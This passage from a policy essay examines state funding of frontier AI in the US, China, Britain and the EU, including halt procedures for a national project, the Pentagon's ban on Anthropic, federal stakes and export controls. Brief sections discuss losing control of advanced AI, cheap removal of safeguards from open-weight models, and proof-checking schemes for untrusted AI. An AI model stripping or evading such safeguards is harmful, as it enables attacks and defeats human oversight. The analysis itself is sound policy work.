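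Centralisation could also reduce the number of competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act to direct so many chips to its project that nobody else in the country could do a frontier training run. Lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts.

How much an American project would improve safety depends on how it affects the rivalry with China. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, two completely hostile teams are nearly or just as likely to cause a disaster as five moderately hostile ones. So if the project replaced rival companies but made the contest with China much more hostile, most of the benefit of having fewer competitors would disappear.

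I find the claim that one project would be easier to halt more convincing.

A company that pauses today falls behind its competitors, which is the reason Jared Kaplan gave when Anthropic dropped its pledge. A single project would have no domestic competitors. OpenAI's board backed down in 2023 partly because the staff could move to Microsoft and continue their work there. If one project had all the chips, its staff would have nowhere comparable to go.

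Hastings-Woodhouse sets out how a halt could work:

1. Technical teams report to the leadership every quarter, after every set increase in effective compute, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list.
2. Before each new stage, the project must make a positive case that going ahead is safe.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or refuses the training of new models.
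4. Both the leadership and the technical staff can trigger an emergency pause.

The reporting thresholds would be lower than the pause thresholds, so that the board has time to act. She also wants the project to be willing to give up the goal of building AGI quickly if it finds no safe way to do so.

That would be hard for a project whose founding law required it to race. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because it became clear that Germany had none.

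### The case against

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would try to stop an American project. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. A site that uses several gigawatts is impossible to hide, and China would have strong reasons to act if it believed that the project was about to give the United States lasting dominance or lose control of a dangerous system. It could begin with spying, go on to cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and in the extreme case attack power plants or data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

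One weakness of this argument is that it also applies to private laboratories, since a superintelligent system built by OpenAI would worry China too. Still, a declared national race makes American intentions clearer. It could either delay or speed up frontier capabilities, because sabotage would slow the American project while a larger Chinese programme might bring capabilities forward.

The Future of Life Institute objected to the goal itself. Its president, Max Tegmark, called an AGI race "a suicide race" in a November 2024 response to the Commission. He argued that nobody knows how to control a system that is better than people at AI research, so the country that builds one first does not win anything. He wanted the United States to develop AI tools for specific purposes instead. If he is right, moving the race from companies to the government would not solve the main problem.

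Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compared a national project with three other strategies in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They think such a project would have to stay ahead of its rivals, prevent theft, keep control of its AI and avoid a war, and that failing at any of these could be catastrophic. They prefer an internationally agreed halt.

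A national project would also concentrate power. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. AGI could be more dangerous than a bomb in this respect, because a leader who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, and AI systems could do much of their work.

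Secrecy would also reduce outside scrutiny. The public learned about the Hugging Face break-in because the victim disclosed it, and California could then sue OpenAI. If a classified project had a similar accident, there might be no disclosure and no lawsuit. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal auditors, protected channels for dissent and a separate team to estimate risks. These would be valuable, but outsiders would have to take the government's word that they worked.

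### Who would pay and who would control it

The objections don't apply equally to every design, because a project could use public money without being controlled by a single government, or private money without relying on the current set of companies.

| Design | Who pays | Who controls it | Likely effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style programme | American taxpayers | A federal agency, through contracts | Faster if it pools chips and aims to race |
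| Allied public-private partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | The partners, under American leadership | Slow start, then faster once it pools chips |
| CERN-like laboratory | Member states | A council of those states | Slow start; possibly one more competitor |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Company boards, under the host country's laws | Close to today's, or faster with more capital |

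Unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo was a public programme run by a civilian agency, and Congress debated its budget every year. NASA's funding peaked in the mid-1960s and had fallen well before the first moon landing. Annual budgets therefore gave Congress a way to slow the programme. The multiyear contracts in the Commission's proposal would weaken that control.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an allied partnership. It would begin with a pilot, grow if that went well, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Countries would have a reason to accept the rules because only those with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks the partnership would be more legitimate and less threatening than a project run by one country or by large technology companies.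 He also expects institutions like this to take years or decades to build, which is a serious drawback if dangerous capabilities arrive sooner.

Member states fund CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council, which gives small countries real influence. But CERN publishes its results, whereas a frontier AI laboratory would have to keep its weights secret from many of its staff's home countries. Bostrom also doubts that an international body could move quickly enough to compete. If it could not absorb the existing companies, it would become another competitor.

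Bostrom's own design keeps AGI development in one or more companies and lets people and governments worldwide buy shares. Different classes of share could carry one, ten or a thousand votes, and no foreign country could own more than, say, 20%. The host government would set safety rules and could stop work on more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalise the company. He hopes that rivals with a stake in the company's success would have less reason to race against it or sabotage it, though he admits that shares alone would not persuade them to give up their own projects today.

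He also argues that this would be fairer than nationalisation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned a national project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is modest, and it is a poor guide to control, because large shareholders and founders often have most of the votes.

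At Anthropic, for example, the public and foreign state funds can share in the profits, but the founders control the general vote. Wider shareholding would also give developers more capital, so under Bostrom's design, only the host government's safety rules could slow them down.

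## The US government as host, customer and possible shareholder

The US government offers leading AI developers land for data centres, buys their models, tests those models for dangerous abilities and has discussed owning shares in the companies. It has no single national project to build AGI, and the federal sums are small compared with private investment. The greater concern is that the government is best placed to slow these companies down but gains from their growth.

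### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a national programme to use AI in scientific research. The order compares the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy runs the mission, and the department and its national laboratories partly grew out of that project.

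Under the order, the department must build a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform. It will combine the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing with the government's scientific data. Researchers are to use it to train "scientific foundation models" (large models for fields such as biology or materials) and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one problem.

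The order provided no money and made the work subject to what Congress appropriates. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). More than 15 agencies are contributing data and research facilities as well as grants, so the $5 billion probably doesn't all pay for computing power.

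Most of the work is applied science. Researchers will look for the causes of chronic disease, study rare childhood cancers, model the power grid and try to speed up the design and certification of nuclear weapon components. The Energy Department says it aims to double the productivity of American research (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*).

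The Genesis Mission is unusual among state programmes because companies subsidise the government as well as being paid by it. On 8 October 2026, eleven companies promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credit, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, which include Anthropic and Google, promised the remaining $700 million between them.

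These gifts may cost the companies less than their stated value, since computing credit usually costs a supplier less than it charges customers. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*, reports that Nvidia will also spread its $1 billion over five years and has not itemised it. He points out that the next generation of American scientists will learn to work with Nvidia's hardware and software as a result. The companies therefore get future customers, along with some goodwill from a government that regulates them.

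### Does Genesis speed up frontier AI?

In his order, Trump promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which covers both better AI and wider use of it. The spending mostly supports wider use. The federal and corporate commitments total about $7.4 billion over several years, which is less than Anthropic's compute bill for a single quarter and about 1% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone.

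Specialized scientific models, such as those that predict how a material behaves, may be valuable to science, and in biology they may be dangerous, without bringing general-purpose AI any closer. While chips are scarce, using them for cancer research also leaves fewer for OpenAI to use for training.

Some of the mission could still help frontier developers later. One project combines frontier AI with data from chip factories to design more efficient chips, partly for AI computing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has set up an institute to study cooling, power supply and system design for data centres, according to FedScoop's *National labs work to optimize AI infrastructure amid Genesis Mission*. If this research succeeds, every developer's money will buy more compute, though probably not for some years. Developers may also learn a good deal from how scientists use their models on hard problems.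 How much they can learn depends on the data-use and model-sharing agreements that the order requires the department to draw up.

The order requires the department to protect against theft by vetting outside users, enforcing cybersecurity standards and following the rules on classified information and exports. It has no comparable rules for keeping AI agents within their limits, even though it calls for them to automate experiments.

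The government probably affects the pace of frontier AI more through land and electricity than through Genesis. OpenAI's Ohio campus is partly on Energy Department land, and the department plans to offer developers other sites, according to its page *Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2024). It is also trying to speed up large grid projects. New sites often wait years for power, so this can bring training capacity online sooner even if the government spends very little.

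### The intelligence agencies' chips

Intelligence agencies need computing power they can trust with secret data. The government reportedly plans to spend about $9 billion on AI chips for them. This is also only about 1% of the four technology companies' capital spending, but it would be enough to matter if the agencies used the chips for training. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions for their national project, $9 billion buys the equivalent of about 160,000 H100s. At the usual precision, these could perform about 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than the estimated training compute for Grok 4. At the lower precision Berg and Ho also assumed, the chips could perform twice as many.

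The agencies have little reason to train a frontier model themselves when they can buy one. They would more likely use the chips to run existing models on their own data. The chip purchase would then help developers only through the fees they earn, and the agencies would compete with them for chips.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows what the state can demand as a customer. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic kept its bans on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

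On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary and doesn't cover a supplier openly enforcing its contract. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

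The other law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulation. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press report in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

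Other federal agencies can keep buying Claude under the ruling. The Energy Department is accepting Anthropic's help with its mission, and the Pentagon itself has remained interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company's products are too risky to use.

The Pentagon has a reasonable concern. A military that relies on a model needs to know it will work in an emergency, and elected governments normally decide what soldiers may lawfully do. But the Pentagon could have addressed this by ending the contract and buying from another supplier. Hegseth's order goes further and stops contractors from choosing Claude for Pentagon work.

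The court's reasoning could also apply to every other leading developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. In October, seventeen former national security officials asked the full court to reconsider, warning that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

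On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged that the full court would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

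The ban has had little visible effect on Anthropic's capital. The contract was worth about 1% of its sales in the first half of 2026, and in November, with the ban in force, the company raised more than $90 billion from the public. So losing the Pentagon as a customer probably hasn't slowed Anthropic much. But the ban gives every developer that wants military business a reason to accept fewer restrictions.

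### Proposals for federal shareholdings

The idea of a federal stake in AI developers came partly from OpenAI. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing it with Altman for more than a year when it became public in June 2026. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund that might pay dividends to American households. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and Trump said his and Sanders's economic views "aren't that far apart".

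Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Trump had named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible participants, but that Anthropic was staying out. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting each leading developer give the government 5% of its shares, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). When Time asked Trump that autumn about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

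In November Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia as well, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. White House officials described him as serious about the idea, but he had not raised it with Nvidia by the start of December, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

| Company | Stake | Position in early December 2026 |
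|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9%, for $8.9 billion | Agreed in August 2025 |
| OpenAI and other leading developers | 5% each, donated (Altman) | Proposed; no agreement announced |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies | 50% (Sanders) | Proposed |
| Nvidia | No size given | Trump is considering it |

Trump himself mentions Intel as the precedent. The government paid for its stake in the chip maker with grants it had already awarded but not yet handed over. It got 433.3 million shares at about $20.50 each, but no board seat and no special right to information, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Mint reports that the stake was worth roughly $41 billion by late October, down from a peak of $61 billion.

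The Intel method is hard to apply to AI developers. Nvidia, for instance, has no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares. Trump's administration has announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, and analysts told Mint that many of them rest on untested legal authority. Trump said he had worried that owning Nvidia shares might expose the government to charges of insider trading, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

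A donated stake would bring the company no money, so it would not directly speed up AI development. It might do so indirectly by making the government more willing to rescue the company, since a 5% stake is worth about $62.5 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation. Lenders who expected a rescue would charge OpenAI less interest, and it could then afford more computing power.

### Owner and regulator

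Some supporters of public ownership hope it would give the government more control over a dangerous technology. That depends on the terms of the shares. In its 2025 deal over US Steel, the government got a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions. A similar share in an AI company could let the government block the release of a dangerous model without waiting for a new law. An ordinary 5% stake would give it very little power, because OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the board and Anthropic's founders hold most of the general votes.

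The government can also influence these companies without owning any of them. The president controls export licences and federal contracts, so his requests are difficult to ignore. The government held no shares in OpenAI when it reportedly asked the company to delay GPT-5.6. In November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive after Trump intervened. Huang had stepped down less than two weeks earlier over a national security controversy.

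The opposing argument is that ownership would make the government a worse regulator. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market research group, told CBS News that the government would be a referee with "a personal stake in the teams". It might favor the companies it partly owned over their competitors. Altman's proposal would partly address this, because the government would have less reason to favor one leading developer if they all gave up a 5% stake. But the government would then profit from the growth of the whole group, so it would lose money whenever it slowed that growth. It would also have a reason to protect these companies from new competitors.

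The purely financial conflict of interest is smaller than it looks. If delaying a model reduced OpenAI's value by $50 billion, a 5% government stake would lose $2.5 billion, or about three hours of federal spending. A treasury that cared about the public interest would not risk a catastrophe for that amount. The government also already gains from successful companies through a 21% tax on profits, which would usually bring in more than a 5% shareholding.

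Politicians may care more about these sums than a treasury would. Trump can claim the gain on Intel as a personal success, and a fall in the value of a national AI fund would be just as visible. If the fund paid dividends, millions of households would have a small reason to oppose strict rules. OpenAI's 5% comes to less than $500 per household, so the annual payments would be modest unless the companies grew enormously, and voters would therefore have an interest in that growth.

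The government already has one source of income that conflicts with its security aims. Since January 2026 it has taken a share, which Mint puts at around 15–20%, of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China. Although this isn't ownership, the Treasury earns more when the government approves more exports. The USCC credits export restrictions with keeping China well behind in computing power.

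Testing AI models creates another conflict of interest. The Energy Department tests models for their ability to help with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber attacks, but it also runs Genesis, accepts computing credit from the models' developers and offers them land. If the government owned shares too, a bad test result would be inside information about its own investment. Even if its testers were honest, outsiders would have more reason to doubt a favourable result. A separate testing agency with its own budget would reduce this problem.

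On balance, the 5% proposal is poorly suited to improving safety, because it would give the government a financial interest in the companies' growth but little extra control over what they build. A golden share with no claim on profits would give it more control without that financial interest. But this would improve safety only if the government used its control for that purpose, and the Pentagon has so far used its power over Anthropic to demand fewer restrictions.

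## State funding in China

The Chinese state invests heavily in AI, but mostly in chips and young companies rather than the few laboratories close to the frontier. DeepSeek, the best known of these laboratories, reached that point with funding from a hedge fund's profits. American supporters of faster AI spending often cite China's spending in their arguments.

### Funds, vouchers and shareholdings

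The central government mainly works through investment funds, which buy shares in companies.

| Fund | Set up | Announced size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, first phase | 2014 | 139 billion yuan | Chip manufacturing |
| National chip fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| National chip fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
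| National AI fund | 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | AI start-ups |
| Shenzhen's fund | 2025 | 10 billion yuan | AI and robotics |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | About 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | Young technology companies |

Actual spending is lower than the announced totals and harder to trace. Six state banks promised about a third of the money in the third chip fund, and they have ten years to pay it in. That fund is also a partner in the AI fund, so adding the two totals counts some money twice. The trillion yuan for young companies is a target that includes private money the government hopes to attract. China's 2025 budget set aside 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*, but that covers every field of research.

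Some state funding replaces private investment that has left. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture capital in 2018, but only about 20% in 2023. An American order restricting investment in Chinese AI then drove more of them out. To the extent that state funds replaced this lost investment, they maintained the pace of development.

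Local governments invest too. In March 2025 alone, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, a developer with roots in Tsinghua University. In the first nine months of 2025, telecoms companies and other public-sector clients also supplied 43% of Zhipu's revenue from installing models on clients' own computers, according to the prospectus examined in ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Zhipu's rival MiniMax has sought much less government money.

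The Chinese state subsidises computing power in several ways. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers in 2025, and some local governments have cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that use Chinese chips. The central government is also building a national network to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) warns that officials have wasted some of this effort by allocating AI chips poorly among companies.

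The state sometimes gets control for very little money. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. This arrangement resembles the golden share in US Steel more than the 5% stakes Altman proposed.

### How much does the state contribute?

In November 2026 the US House Committee on Homeland Security and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the two chairmen claim that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Both chairmen are Republicans, and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems. Their report presents the congressional majority's case for that ban.

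All three kinds of support exist, but a company's heavy losses aren't evidence that the state is covering them. OpenAI also loses a lot of money, and private investors cover its losses.

Independent researchers describe a smaller role for the state. RAND finds that private technology companies drive most of the growth in Chinese AI, and that state support makes them more competitive. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* finds that Chinese AI companies rely mainly on share sales and bank loans, and predicts that state investment will stay focused on chips. State and private funding are hard to separate, though, because state-owned banks do most of the lending in China.

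Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion of data centre investment in the United States. The Chinese figure is more than the announced size of all three chip funds combined. Some of it is indirect state spending, because the companies include three state-owned telecoms operators.

### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which trades using computer models. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in October 2022.

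DeepSeek became famous for reporting that its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost only $5.6 million to train. The company calculated that figure from 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and notes in its technical paper that it excludes earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost around $1.6 billion.

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took

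6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If methods improve 3x a year, matching GPT-4 by then should have taken about a seventh of its compute. V3 used slightly more than that but was clearly better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend in efficiency. It hadn't broken the link between compute and capability.

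The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, called the story that DeepSeek is a privately funded start-up "a carefully constructed myth" and claimed that the company was failing until Chinese agencies, military contractors and state-owned companies rescued it, according to the Washington Examiner's *China's AI 'myth'*. Liang still held nearly 90% of DeepSeek in 2026, which is evidence against a large state investment in shares but doesn't rule out state help with hardware or data centres. A 2025 House report also linked DeepSeek to a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou, according to CyberScoop, but that link doesn't establish how much money or equipment, if any, the company received.

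DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026. It raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, and Liang put in about $3 billion, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most outsiders had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, and they got no votes and cannot sell for five years.

The national AI fund got better terms. It invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell when it likes, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Earlier plans at one point had it leading the round, but it put in only about $150 million, or about 2% of both the money DeepSeek raised and the fund's announced size. The state's share was therefore too small to affect DeepSeek's pace much, whatever influence its votes may bring.

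By October DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion more, with Tencent's backing (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*). DeepSeek's early models show that a small, well-equipped team can come close to the frontier some months after others reach it, but not that anyone can get there first on such a budget. Liang's fundraising suggests he doesn't expect to reach the frontier first without more money.

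### What money can't buy

In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Tencent had the same problem on a larger scale. Rhodium Group reports that Tencent's capital spending declined gradually in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips.

Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-making machines, isn't allowed to sell them to China. Chinese producers also have trouble making enough logic and memory chips, and Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, software that most AI developers already know how to use. The USCC listed these constraints in its 2026 report, according to UA.News. Money can ease some of them, which is the purpose of the chip funds, but it takes years. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei's chips, so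 Chinese hardware can at least serve a large model to customers.

Chip supply in China has eased a little, as the Chinese chip maker SMIC is producing more and Nvidia began shipping its H200 chips there in August. As supply eases, money becomes the tighter limit. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. If the US government allows more chip sales to China, state funding will speed up Chinese AI more than it does now.

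Chinese companies have also rented the computing power of advanced chips they couldn't buy. An American rule of October 2023 banned exports of these chips to other countries if they were for a Chinese company, but it didn't explicitly cover renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

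On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency for export controls, issued a rule against this. It works as follows, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026):

1. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.
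2. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than this.
3. Capacity in linked data centres counts together.
4. If a foreign data centre starts offering such access later, its owner needs permission, even for chips it already has.

An H100 scores about 16,000 on this measure, so the limit is about 750 H100s. In 100 days they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than V3's training run and about 0.5% of the estimate for Grok 4. A Chinese company could still rent enough for useful experiments, but not for a frontier training run. If it rented below the limit from several unconnected data centres, it could run more experiments, but it would struggle to use them together for one large run.

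The rule may not last in this form. BIS had advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore treats the rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's powers. BIS now maintains that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. In December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* judged that the US government would probably settle between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly.

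### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Mahmood (2026), who advocates stronger measures against China, cited this estimate to a House committee. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the lag at about 6.5 months.

The think tank also estimated that American developers, who have about 16 times as much training compute as Chinese developers, should lead by about 13 months. The measured lag is only half that. The 13-month estimate is close to the 15 months estimated for a national project with the same increase in compute.

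The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American officials accuse Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect those answers on a large scale. The difference could also come partly from published research, or from methods Chinese developers worked out because they were short of chips. If distillation explains most of the difference, American investors are also paying for some of China's progress.

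Chinese models' lag behind American ones varies by task. On Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026. A lead of that size means people preferred the American answer about 56% of the time. Preferences in ordinary conversation are a poor measure of how well models do difficult work.

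The evidence on hacking is more worrying. The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's maker had considered it too dangerous for general release. A joint American and British assessment found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was well behind the latest American models at hacking. Both findings can be true because the best American models have improved since Mythos Preview.

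Five months may be enough for software companies to fix many of the flaws such a model can find, but it is a short time to prepare for attackers who can download the model and remove its safeguards. The chairmen say removing them costs a few thousand dollars in compute. Chinese funding therefore seems to have little effect on when a capability first appears, but it could greatly affect when anyone can use it without restrictions.

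### Who responds to whom?

American officials regularly cite China when they ask for money, as the USCC did for its Manhattan Project proposal and the House committees did for their open-weight initiative. Uren (2026) writes in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that American models would cost companies up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. He finds the committees vague about the specific security risks but supports a publicly backed American alternative.

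There is less evidence that Chinese progress has increased American spending. When DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day because investors thought AI might need fewer chips. Large American technology companies went on to spend more, but they already had customers waiting for capacity. R1 did affect the timing of releases. Altman called it "invigorating" to have a new competitor and promised that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

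The State Council justified its 2017 AI plan partly by noting that other major countries had made AI a national strategy. But China set up its first chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American export controls of 2022. The second fund was about 50% larger than the first, and the third, founded 19 months after the controls, was about two-thirds larger than the second. The controls may have made the third fund bigger, but the funds were already growing before then.

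Hindustan Times' *How China Is Girding for an AI Battle With the U.S* reports that Beijing increased its spending as Washington tightened restrictions. The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power* (2026) reports that CICC, a state-backed Chinese investment bank, attributes the country's focus on chips to its restricted access to foreign ones. Both articles describe a response to American export controls, not to American investment in AI. RAND finds that Chinese leaders talk less about a race to AGI than about using AI in industry. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan fits this, since its main targets are for how widely people and companies use AI.

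China's AI investment is less than a fifth of America's, and its state has directed most of its effort elsewhere. This weakens the claim that American developers must keep spending at full speed because China is doing the same. A seven-month pause in the United States would also not necessarily use up a seven-month lead. Chinese developers could catch up with published American models by distilling them, but they would then have nothing better to copy and far less compute to go further on their own. They could still go further by stealing the weights of unreleased models, so the value of a pause would depend on how well American developers protected those weights.

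## Public money in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union have much less money for AI than the United States or China. The British government pays for testing of frontier models and research on making them safe. The EU is helping to fund large computing centres so that European developers can catch up. Neither spends enough to buy the chips that would change when frontier capabilities arrive. Safety research could still change that timing for little money if its methods also made models more capable, as has happened before.

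### Britain's testers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million. AISI has reported a budget of £66 million a year (about $88 million) and a technical staff of over 100. Its annual budget is less than Anthropic spent on compute on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

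Companies let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test leading models before release, but no British law requires them to. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised early access in 2023. Politico reported the following spring that only Google DeepMind had provided any pre-release access. By the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart had also tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 both companies gave AISI versions of their models with some safeguards removed, and said they had fixed weaknesses the testers found.

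AISI can't block a release, so its tests delay one only if the developer chooses to wait for them. The tests may even help a developer release sooner, since they provide free expert testing.

### The Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI

AISI also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to the AI Security Institute, or an average of roughly £450,000 each. The British, Canadian and Australian governments support it, as do charities, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI gave £5.6 million, equal to about a fifth of the amount awarded in the first round.

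The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research for the British government, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its original idea was to make an AI system prove that its proposals were safe:

1. Experts describe a situation mathematically, such as the running of a power grid, and specify what must not happen.
2. An AI system proposes what to do and supplies a proof that, under this description, the chance of a forbidden outcome stays below a set limit.
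3. A simple program checks the proof and rejects the proposal if the proof fails.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody would have to trust the AI system that wrote it. But the proof applies only to the mathematical description, so if the experts leave out a way for the grid to fail, a valid proof offers no protection against it.

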